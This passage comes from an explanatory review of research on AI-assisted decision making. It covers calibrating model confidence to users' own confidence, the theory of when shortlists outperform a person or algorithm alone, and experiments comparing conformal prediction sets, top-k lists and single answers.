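One way to achieve this is to collect past cases in which users stated their confidence before seeing the model's. The system sorts the cases by the user's confidence, divides each group into bins by the model's confidence, and replaces the model's figure with the share of right answers in the bin. In the quiz example, it would replace 60% with 75% for a doubtful user and 38% for a fairly sure one. It would replace 80% with 60% for the doubtful user and 93% for the fairly sure one. A user who accepted every answer scored above 50% would then make all 150 good decisions.

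This takes more work than ordinary calibration. The system has to ask users how sure they are before it shows its own figure, and it needs enough past cases at each level of user confidence. The method also does part of the user's job, because the new figure already accounts for any information the user's confidence adds.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of the problem in existing data on four tasks, with 15,063 predictions by 471 people. People dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised American cities and guessed from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They did better with the AI's advice than without it on all four tasks, but even with advice they beat the AI alone only on the city task, where human-alignment was closest. On paintings, the AUROC was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with advice and 0.87 for the AI alone. Four tasks are too few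 to separate the effect of alignment from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

### A card game that varied alignment

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a more direct test with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, a computer picked a random card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence that the picked card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could change their guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth 12 pence, and a wrong one lost a point.

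The AI was calibrated by design. Each estimate appeared with two piles, one with more red cards than the estimate implied and the other with correspondingly fewer. To vary alignment, the researchers changed which 21 cards participants saw:

| Cards shown to participants | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's estimate | 0.10 | 0.090 |
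| Biased towards the AI's estimate | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards the estimate, AI recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When the cards were biased towards the AI's estimate, participants tended to see too few red cards from the redder pile and too many from the other one. So for any given AI estimate, those who felt surest of red often bet on the pile with fewer red cards. This is the same reversal as in the quiz example. An ordinary calibration check would not have revealed it, because the calibration error was lower here than with a random sample of cards.

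Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report how often the final guess was the better bet, meaning the colour of most cards in the pile. This measure removes the luck of the draw. They don't compare earnings, although points were worth money. When a participant's first guess was the worse bet, the two better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. When the first guess was already the better bet, those groups kept it one or two percentage points less often.

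The 15-point difference probably overstates the benefit of alignment, because the groups also saw different cards. Cards biased towards the AI's estimate pulled people's first guesses in the same direction, so the AI had fewer chances to correct a bad guess. The theory also doesn't fully explain the difference. The best rational rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group, so people in the least aligned group had nearly as much to gain from the AI but gained less.

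Recalibration gives a cleaner comparison, since both groups saw the same kinds of piles and the same bias. The researchers used 302 of the 703 participants to measure how people's confidence related to the true share of red cards, then adjusted the AI's estimates for a new group. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The new group's final guess was the better bet about two percentage points more often, whether the first guess was good or bad, though the evidence was strong only when it was good. Recalibration worked, but the gain was small even in a game designed to test it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain with more data or finer bins.

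### Learning when to follow the model

People who use the same model repeatedly might learn for themselves when to follow it. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, worked out how alignment affects the speed of this learning.

Suppose a person's own confidence has four levels and the model's has ten. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the right decision separately for each of the 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they only need to learn four thresholds, one for each level of their own confidence, such as "when I'm doubtful, say yes if the model is at least 70% confident". Every case where they felt doubtful helps them learn that threshold, whatever the model's confidence was.

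The paper measures learning by *regret*, which is the total value lost over T decisions compared with always using the best policy. Without alignment, there are problems on which any learner's regret grows at least in proportion to

√(levels of own confidence × levels of model confidence × T)

With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to the order of

√(levels of own confidence × T × log T)

The number of levels in the model's confidence no longer matters, so a finer scale doesn't slow learning down.

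The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Except in the census task, learning thresholds led to less regret than learning each combination separately, even in the least aligned version of the card game. Thresholds only require that, at any given level of the person's own confidence, "yes" is more likely to be right when the model is more confident. This was not true in the census task.

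The experiment had no new participants, so it doesn't show that people learn this way. The algorithms also received the correct answer after every decision, which people often don't. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the customer would have repaid it.

### How the model's confidence changes people's own

To know when to follow a model, people have to judge their own chance of being right. Seeing the model's confidence can make that judgement worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%. People were right 64% of the time alone.

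During the second stage, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. Some became more confident and others less, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In the final stage, without the AI, their confidence was still closer to 80% than at the start. Telling people immediately whether each prediction was right reduced this shift and left no significant lasting change. The shift was similar whether the AI advised people, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched.

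Drifting towards the AI's confidence can improve or worsen a person's calibration, depending on where they start. Someone who is right 64% of the time and 70% confident becomes more overconfident by moving towards 80%. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer improved theirs.

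When the AI acted as an adviser, people with larger calibration errors also had lower final accuracy, with a correlation of −0.22. They rejected both correct and wrong advice more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to inflated self-confidence, which makes people stick to their own answers. The correlation was stronger, at −0.43, when the system automatically used whichever prediction had the higher confidence. Such a system picks the wrong prediction more often when people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

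These correlations don't prove that drift reduced anyone's accuracy, because people with poor calibration may differ in other ways. Also, no group made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice could explain some of the change in confidence.

People's confidence can also follow the model's from one case to the next. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was very certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. This can be reasonable if the AI is less certain about harder cases. But a system that recalibrates to people's own confidence will need new data if using the model changes what users mean by "fairly sure".

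### Highlighting uncertain details in search

The most encouraging results come from marking individual details instead of scoring the whole answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. Those using the tool took 1.6 minutes on average, compared with 3.4 for those using ordinary search, with similar accuracy on easy questions. The last question involved a car whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong, and 47% of the tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of people using ordinary search.

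The second experiment tested whether highlighting could reduce this reliance on errors. All 120 participants used a tool based on GPT-3, which the researchers chose because it provided token probabilities. One group saw a measurement highlighted in red if its main token ("47" in 47.2, for example) had a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the other measurements highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text.

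| Display | Correct choices on the hard question |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% |
| Red highlights only | 53% |
| Red and green highlights | 58% |

Accuracy on the easy questions was high with all three displays. The improvement on the hard question came mostly from people rechecking the figures. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people who began with a single query comparing both cars. Without highlighting, only two of 19 asked a useful follow-up, on the easy question just before the last one or on the hard one. With highlighting, five of 24 did so on the easy question and 15 of 31 on the hard one. Highlighting therefore increased checking mainly where the answer was wrong.

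People could act on this signal because it marked a particular number. Someone who saw a cargo figure in red knew what to check and could do it with one more query. With a single confidence score of 60% for the whole answer, they would have had to work out which part was doubtful.

The signal was also unusually accurate because the researchers put the correct measurements into a hidden prompt for every query except the first one on the hard question. The model's confidence was therefore usually high when it was right and low when it was wrong, and asking again usually produced the right number. Even with these advantages, more than 40% of people who saw highlights chose the wrong car. A real search tool might give a wrong figure with high confidence or repeat its mistake. The experiment shows that many people will use a good warning, but not that token probabilities usually provide one.

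Highlighting did not help in a newer experiment with more realistic confidence signals. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding, and they saw one of four displays:

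| Display | People's accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence information | 65.7% | 67.4% |
| One score for the whole answer | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 64.8% | 73.0% |

No display significantly changed accuracy, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, by about the same amount whether the model was right or wrong. Showing a score for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers. Step scores also made people check less. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%.

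The signal was less useful here than in the car experiment for several reasons. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers whose confidence scores were accurate, and they suspect the model was often overconfident when it was wrong. Highlighting every uncertain word also doesn't separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about phrasing, since a model can split its probability between two words that mean the same thing. And medical claims are harder to check than a car's measurements. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half right.

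## Why can a shortlist do better than the model or the person alone?

A person choosing from an algorithm's shortlist can find the best option more often than either would alone if the two make different mistakes. Researchers call this *complementarity*. The algorithm sometimes removes the option that would have misled the person, and the person sometimes corrects the algorithm's order. Complementarity is possible even when the two are equally accurate, but the gain is small and easy to lose. In the simplest case, it disappears once the algorithm's order has slightly more than a fifth of the weight in the person's judgement.

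### An algorithm that narrows and a person who picks

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) provides the basic theory. In its setup, an algorithm and a person try to pick the best of n items. The algorithm ranks all n and shows the person its top k as an unordered set, and the person picks the one they rank highest themselves. With k = 1 the algorithm decides alone, and with k = n the person does.

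Both rankings contain random errors, which follow the *Mallows model*. It counts a ranking's *inversions*, the pairs of items that are in the wrong order, and makes rankings with more inversions less likely:

P(ranking) = e^(−φ × inversions) / Z

The accuracy parameter φ is zero for someone who ranks at random and rises with skill. Z is the sum of e^(−φ × inversions) over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to one.

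Take three items, A, B and C, in order from best to worst, and give both parties an accuracy of 1. Each extra inversion then makes a ranking about 2.7 times less likely:

| Ranking | Inversions | e^(−inversions) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1.000 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
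| C, B, A | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

The third column adds up to Z = 2.056. A comes first in the top two rows, so either party alone finds it 48.6% + 17.9% = 66.5% of the time.

Now let the algorithm show its top two. It leaves out whichever item it ranks last, and the person chooses between the others:

| List | How often it appears | Person picks A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| A and C | 24.5% | 84.4% |
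| B and C | 9.0% | Never |

The 73.1% is the total probability of the three rankings that put A above B, and the 84.4% is the total for the three that put A above C. Because the two parties' errors are independent, we can multiply:

0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.844 = 0.693

Together they find A 69.3% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than either does alone.

The list helps the person when A is their second choice and the algorithm removes their wrong first choice but keeps A, which happens 8.8% of the time. It hurts when A is their first choice and the algorithm removes it, which happens 6.0% of the time. The 8.8% depends on the algorithm not sharing the person's mistake. If the two rankings were always identical, the algorithm would never remove the person's first choice, and the pair would stay at 66.5%.

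### Good events and bad events

To prove that the gain is general, Donahue and colleagues compare the pair with the algorithm alone. They call a combination of rankings a *good event* if the pair finds the best item and the algorithm alone misses it, and a *bad event* if the reverse happens. The pair beats the algorithm if good events have a higher total probability than bad events.

Each good event has exactly one bad partner, which comes from swapping the best item with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings. For example, suppose A is the best item, the algorithm ranks the items C, A, B, and the person ranks them A, B, C. The list contains C and A, and the person picks A, so this is a good event. After A and C are swapped, the algorithm ranks the items A, C, B and the person ranks them C, B, A. The list still contains A and C, but the person now picks C, so this is the bad partner.

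The good event has two inversions in total and the bad one has four, so the good event is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable (3.2% against 0.4%). With three items there are six such pairs of events. The two events in each of the other five pairs are equally probable, so the whole gain of 2.8 points comes from this pair.

Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair always gains when the algorithm shows two of three or more items, both parties are equally accurate and their errors are independent. In a good event with a two-item list, the best item must be the algorithm's second choice. Swapping it with the algorithm's first choice in both rankings turns the good event into a bad one. The swap removes exactly one inversion from the algorithm's ranking and adds at least one to the person's, so the bad event can't be more probable than the good one.

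The proof doesn't depend much on the Mallows model, since it only requires that swaps like these don't make the combination more probable. The researchers also simulated a different kind of error, in which each party sees every item's true value plus random noise. Equally accurate parties also gained in that simulation when two of ten items were shown.

### What happens when the person trusts the algorithm's order

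So far the person has ranked the items without knowing the algorithm's order. Seeing that order could cause *anchoring*, which pulls the person's judgement towards it. In the extreme case, the person treats the algorithm's order as the true order and makes random errors around it.

With the same accuracy of 1, this person keeps the algorithm's first choice 73.1% of the time and switches to its second choice 26.9% of the time. They find A if the algorithm ranked it first and they keep it, or if the algorithm ranked it second and they switch:

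0.665 × 0.731 + 0.245 × 0.269 = 0.552

The success rate falls to 55.2%, below the 66.5% that the algorithm achieves alone. The anchored person switches to the algorithm's second choice 26.9% of the time whether the algorithm is right or wrong, so their switching gives no information about which item is better. An independent person picks the second choice 24% of the time when the first choice is A and 76% of the time when the second choice is A, so their disagreement with the algorithm helps identify the better item.

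A second theorem shows that full anchoring makes the pair worse than the algorithm alone, for any list shorter than n and any accuracies. An anchored person's errors depend on the algorithm's order, so swapping two items in both rankings doesn't change the probability of the person's ranking given the algorithm's. The algorithm's ranking becomes more probable, because the swap moves the best item to the top. Every bad event is therefore more probable than the good event it is matched with.

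This is an odd kind of trust, since someone who simply accepted the first choice every time would match the algorithm's 66.5%. Partial anchoring is more realistic. Donahue and colleagues give the algorithm's order a weight w and count a ranking's errors as

(1 − w) × inversions against the truth + w × inversions against the algorithm's order

For the three-item example, this formula gives:

| Weight on the algorithm's order | Success rate |
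|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

The pair falls below 66.5% at a weight of about 0.22. In simulations with five items, pairs could still gain if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With stronger anchoring, showing only one item can be best. Hiding the order or shuffling the list should reduce anchoring, but can't remove it if the person has already seen the algorithm's favourite.

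### When one party is more accurate

A more accurate party can gain from a less accurate partner, but the two roles are not equivalent. Here are the results for three items, two of them shown, when one party has an accuracy of 1.3 and the other 1:

| More accurate party | That party alone | Less accurate party alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 74.2% | 66.5% | 74.3% |
| Algorithm | 74.2% | 66.5% | 71.4% |

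The same two levels of skill produce a tiny gain in one arrangement and a loss of almost three points in the other. The algorithm's accuracy matters mainly for getting A onto the list, which happens 91% of the time at an accuracy of 1 and rises only to 94% at 1.3. But the person's accuracy affects every choice from a list that contains A.

For three items with two shown, Donahue and colleagues prove that a person gains from a less accurate algorithm if its accuracy is within 0.3 of theirs and at least 1/1.3 of theirs. When the algorithm is the better party, the range is much narrower. If the person's accuracy is 1, their formulas allow a gain only while the algorithm's is below about 1.14. They also prove that the pair always does better with the more accurate party in the person's role. (The printed statement of this last result has the roles reversed, but the proof is clear.)

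This theory therefore implies that a single answer would be better than a shortlist if algorithms become much more accurate than the people using them. That conclusion applies to finding an item that is best by a shared standard, but not to choices where only the person knows what they want.

### How independent are real errors?

People and language models learn from overlapping sources, so they probably share some mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors on safety-related judgements, compared with 0.60 between two models. When people saw three candidates in random order with the model's confidence hidden, they correctly answered 20.6% of the questions the model had got wrong. Without help, people answered 36.7% of these questions correctly, although this was not a controlled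 comparison.

A correlation of 0.41 doesn't directly contradict the theory, which only requires errors to be independent on any given question. Errors can still be correlated across questions because some questions are hard for everyone. If a person and a model each got 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones right, with equal numbers of each and independent errors within each group, their errors would have a correlation of 0.27. But the lower accuracy with candidates on screen is what we would expect if the list influenced people's judgement.

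Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied numerical predictions instead of lists. They asked when a person who doesn't know how good an AI is can be sure that using its forecast will improve their own. A cautious rule for combining the two forecasts guarantees an improvement if the AI's forecasts contain at least a known minimum of useful signal and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI, a less accurate person or both.

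Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with language models' errors on real forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation, but not always to zero. When errors are correlated, people can still benefit from the AI if they know how reliable it is, but they can't be sure in advance that they will.

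Shared evidence can also mislead people about how much support an answer has. Imagine a doctor and an AI that both base a diagnosis on the same blood test. If the doctor treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, the test counts twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out the consequences for people who always make this mistake:

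| Overlap in evidence | Effect of AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | Helps, even if the AI is weak |
| Intermediate | A weak AI makes decisions worse, and a stronger one can improve them |
| High | Either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with advice |

At every level of overlap, a good enough AI does better alone, unless people also get better at using its advice. Amin and colleagues studied a single recommendation, but people could make the same mistake with shortlists. Someone who already leans towards York may treat its appearance on the list as new evidence, even though they and the model both picked it because the name is familiar.

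### What the person loses by not seeing everything

In the theory, the person can't choose anything outside the list. With three items and a model and person who are equally accurate, this limit doesn't reduce the success rate. Showing two items and letting the person choose achieves 69.3%, and a check of all 36 combinations of rankings shows that no method of combining the two full rankings could beat that without other information about the items.

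The restriction hurts experts. A person with an accuracy of 2 finds A 86.7% of the time alone, but only 82.3% from a two-item list made by an algorithm with an accuracy of 1. The algorithm leaves A off the list 9% of the time, and the expert then can't choose it. An option to look further would help this person if they used it when they had good reason to.

Longer lists leave out the best item less often, but they also give the person more ways to go wrong. These are the results for five items when both parties have an accuracy of 1:

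| Items shown | Best item is on the list | Person picks it if listed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 100% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 69.5% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 65.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 63.6% | 63.6% |

Any list of two to four items does better than the algorithm or the person alone, and a list of two does best. The second column shows the list's *coverage*, the share of cases in which it contains the best item. Choosing the length with the highest coverage would mean showing all five items, which makes no use of the algorithm's ranking.

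### When the algorithm and the person want different things

For films, restaurants and many written replies, the best item depends on who is choosing. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to algorithms whose target ranking differs from the person's. In this version, people still misjudge their own preferences, as when someone orders a dish and then wishes they had chosen another.

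Some disagreement helps. Suppose only A has any value to the person, whose true order is A, B, C. The algorithm now makes its random errors around an order of its own:

| Algorithm's own order | Person ends up with A |
|---|---|
| A, C, B | 74.0% |
| A, B, C (same as the person's) | 69.3% |
| C, A, B | 62.7% |
| B, A, C | 56.2% |
| B, C, A | 25.5% |

Suppose a person values A most, then B, then C. An algorithm that ranks C above B is more useful to them than one that shares their ranking, because it leaves out B more often, and B is the item they most easily mistake for A. Song and colleagues prove that swapping two of the person's least valued items in the algorithm's ranking always helps, and that moving the person's favourite below another item always hurts. If only one item has value, the best algorithm ranks that item first and the rest in the reverse of the person's order.

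This result depends on the runner-up being worth little. If B has some value and C has none, the algorithm that prefers C loses its advantage once B is worth more than about 42% as much as A, because the value lost by missing B then exceeds the value gained by finding A more often. Song and colleagues find similar limits for longer rankings. Disagreement about lower items tends to help people who choose fairly accurately and value one item far above the rest, but it hurts people who choose almost at random.

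The theory also covers people who value several items. Song and colleagues prove that any list longer than one item and shorter than the full set improves the person's average result if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and give each item the person values the same position. The person and the algorithm can disagree completely about the worthless items. This extends the earlier proof, which covered only lists of two and a single valuable item.

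Serving many people with one algorithm is harder. Suppose most users have the order A, B, C, the rest have the order B, A, C, and each user values only their favourite. Everyone has an accuracy of 1, and the system always shows the same two items:

| Fixed list | Majority find their favourite | Minority find their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| A and B | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| A and C | 84.4% | 0% |

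Listing A and B helps everyone. But if the majority makes up 90% of users, listing A and C gives higher average satisfaction, at 76.0% compared with 73.1%. An algorithm that maximises average satisfaction would therefore choose A and C, which doesn't help the minority. This happens whenever the majority exceeds about 87% of users.

Song and colleagues call it *uplift* when every group does better than it would alone. When each person values one item, showing everyone's favourites achieves uplift, as long as that leaves some items out. When the favourites don't fit on one list, varying the list at random can help, because showing an item occasionally greatly benefits those who want it and only slightly reduces the others' satisfaction. Randomness is never needed to maximise average satisfaction, though, since some fixed list always does at least as well.

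The researchers also tried this on about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, with a menu of three of the five kinds. As the simulated diners got better at recognising what they liked, a fixed menu eventually benefited fewer of them. The rankings were real, but the diners' mistakes were simulated, so this tests the maths more than how people behave.

### How the cost of looking changes the best length

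So far, we have assumed that looking at another item takes no time or effort. In the three-item example, the second item raises the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points. If the time and effort of looking at it outweigh 2.8% of the benefit of finding A, the person is better off with a single answer.

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, asked how long a list should be when looking takes effort and the user can also describe what they want. They represent the user's taste and each product as a direction in a space with d features. A product that points in exactly the user's direction has a match of 1, and a random product has an average match of 0. The user's payoff is

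match of the best listed item − search cost × log(list length) − communication cost × information conveyed

If the user says nothing, the system lists random products. For a large number of features, the best list length is roughly e^(αd), where

α = ½ × log(½ + √(¼ + 1/c²))

and c is the search cost multiplied by d. For 15 features, the formula gives:

| c | Cost of doubling the list | Best length |
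|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 36 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 2 |

The lengths are rough because 15 features is not a very large number, but they show how much the best length depends on the effort of looking. They also depend on that effort rising with the logarithm of the length, so that looking through 20 items takes only 4.3 times as much effort as looking through two. That might be reasonable for pictures of shoes. For long reports, it would be closer to ten times as much, and the best list would be much shorter.

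The list also has less to cover when the user describes their taste more clearly. Dong and colleagues first consider a system that samples products from its beliefs about what the user wants, which they take to be the default for generative AI. With this system, the user should say less and see more options as describing preferences gets harder, and do the opposite as looking through options gets harder. If describing preferences is hard enough, the user should say nothing and browse.

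If people can describe their preferences with little enough effort, it is best to show them a single item. Adding a second item takes a fixed amount of extra search effort, which is unlikely to be worthwhile after a precise request. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, where reading several versions is so much work that it makes more sense to put the effort into a careful request.

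A system can also do better than sampling products from its probability distribution over the user's possible tastes. Suppose the user's request has a match of 0.6 with their true taste, and the system shows four products, each with 15 features. Sampled products would typically also have a match of about 0.6 with the request. Dong and colleagues' formula gives an ideal match of about 0.88, so the products should stay closer to the request and vary less. If the system can show only one product, it should follow the request exactly.

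Under this better method, and with many features, mixing the two kinds of effort is no longer useful. The user does best either to describe what they want and get one item, or to say nothing and browse a list, depending on which takes less effort per unit of information.

All these results assume that the user always recognises the best item on the list. This is the biggest difference between this theory and Donahue and colleagues'. People who make mistakes would need shorter lists. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) includes a model of such people, in which the best number of options rises with how reliably they choose.

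The theory also assumes that the system draws each item independently from a wide range. But Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned language models often produce repetitive outputs, so a longer list could take more effort to review without adding real alternatives.

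## Do shortlists beat a single answer in experiments?

In a controlled trial, prediction sets, which get longer when a model is less certain, helped people more than fixed lists of three. The evidence that they beat a single answer is weaker. In a large experiment, people labelled 66% of images correctly when shown prediction sets and 63% when shown the model's top answer with its score. The sets helped more than the top answer when the top answer was wrong, but less when it was right.

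### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It needs past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions about cities and gives each option a probability. For each past question, we calculate how far the model was from being certain of the right answer:

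score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right answer

These are invented scores for nine past questions, from best to worst:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95

We want sets that leave out the right answer at most 20% of the time. One of the nine scores becomes the threshold, and its position in the list is

position = (number of past cases + 1) × (1 − error rate) = 10 × 0.8 = 8

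(rounded up when it isn't a whole number). The eighth score is 0.70. For a new question, the set includes every option that would score 0.70 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.30:

| Option | Clear question | Unclear question |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| York | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Liverpool | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Set | Glasgow | York and Glasgow |

This works because, if the new question is like the nine old ones, the score for its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In eight of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the right answer 80% of the time. Using the seventh score as the threshold would give only 70%, even though 80% of nine is about seven.

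In general, the guarantee is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − error rate

The guarantee holds for any model, good or bad, because a worse model produces longer sets. It needs at least four past cases for an error rate of 20% and at least 19 for 5%. With fewer, it holds only if the set includes every option.

### The guarantee holds only on average

Shortlists with 80% coverage could include the right answer for 100% of the easy half of the questions and 60% of the hard half. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that applied researchers occasionally misread coverage as a guarantee about one particular set. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. Some methods can guarantee it separately for groups chosen in advance, such as patients' age groups, but they need more past cases.

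The average is also taken over the different collections of past cases we could have had. With only nine cases, about one collection in five would produce a threshold whose true coverage is below 70%. With 1,000, the true coverage would nearly always be between 77% and 83%.

The guarantee also fails if new cases differ from the old ones. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases together is equally likely. A threshold set on sharp photographs therefore has no guarantee for blurred ones, and one set on last year's patients may not suit this year's.

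### Variable sets and fixed lists of three

Top-k lists also contain the right answer at some rate, but their fixed length doesn't show how certain the model is. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether varying the length helps people. They recruited 450 people online for three tasks: recognising everyday objects in photos shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences.

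Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers, and one saw a conformal set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the conformal error rate to match how often the top three missed the right answer on past cases. Participants knew this rate but didn't see scores or the model's ranking. They could choose an answer outside the list.

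People were more accurate with variable sets than with lists of three on every task:

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top three contain the right answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Variable set contains it | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of variable set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect size, variable set over top three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

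The effect size is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation of individual accuracy within the groups. On emotions, people were 59.1% accurate with variable sets and 55.4% accurate with lists of three, an effect size of 0.4. Compared with no help, variable sets had effect sizes of 0.8 to 1.0. Lists of three also improved accuracy on emotions and names compared with no help, but their effect on objects was not statistically significant.

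The variable sets were shorter on average, and people could also judge from a set's length how uncertain the model was. The main trial can't separate these two advantages. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues gave 50 new people longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels, with the same target coverage. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about equally well in both versions on sets of the same length, but the longer version had fewer sets with just one label, and people were most accurate on those. Much of the benefit of variable sets therefore seems to come from showing a single answer when the model is confident.

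The trial had no group that saw only the top answer, so it doesn't show that sets beat single answers. On emotions and names, the model alone did better than people with any kind of help. On emotions, the model scored 67.2% and people with variable sets scored 59.1%. Those sets contained the right emotion 91.8% of the time, so people picked it in at most 64% of the cases where it was included. They would have scored higher by always taking the model's first choice, but they couldn't see which one it was.

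The model also had an advantage on the emotion and names tasks. The "right" emotion was the label that the dataset's annotators had chosen, and the model had trained on thousands of their labels. The names model had similar training. The objects model had not trained on the dataset used in its task. People beat it even without help, and variable sets improved their accuracy further, so objects was the only one of the three tasks to show complementarity.

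Sets also passed on some of the model's weaknesses. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Sets clearly saved people time on names but not on the other two tasks.

### Sets and a single scored answer

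Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a group that saw a single answer. They recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels with a search tool. Each correct label earned 25 cents. The researchers left four of the images unaltered and blurred the other 12 or covered them with artificial snow or frost, which made those 12 hard for the model and often for people.

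One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its score, the top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. The conformal set listed labels in order of the model's confidence, without scores.

| Display | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| No predictions | 41% |
| Top answer with score | 63% |
| Ten answers with scores | 64% |
| Prediction set | 66% |

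All three displays helped a lot, and the differences between them were small. The three-point gap between the set and the top answer amounts to half an image out of 16. The model's top answer was right on about 57% of the images participants saw, so people with any of the displays did better than the model alone or people alone.

These averages hide large differences between types of image. Zhang and colleagues called an image easy if the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 49%, and hard otherwise. A label with that much probability is almost always the model's first choice. In the images they used, the top answer was right for every easy one, but for only one of the 20 hard altered ones. The split between easy and hard altered images is therefore nearly a split between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong:

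| Type of image | Average set length | Top answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

(The easy altered images include ten with short sets and ten with longer ones.)

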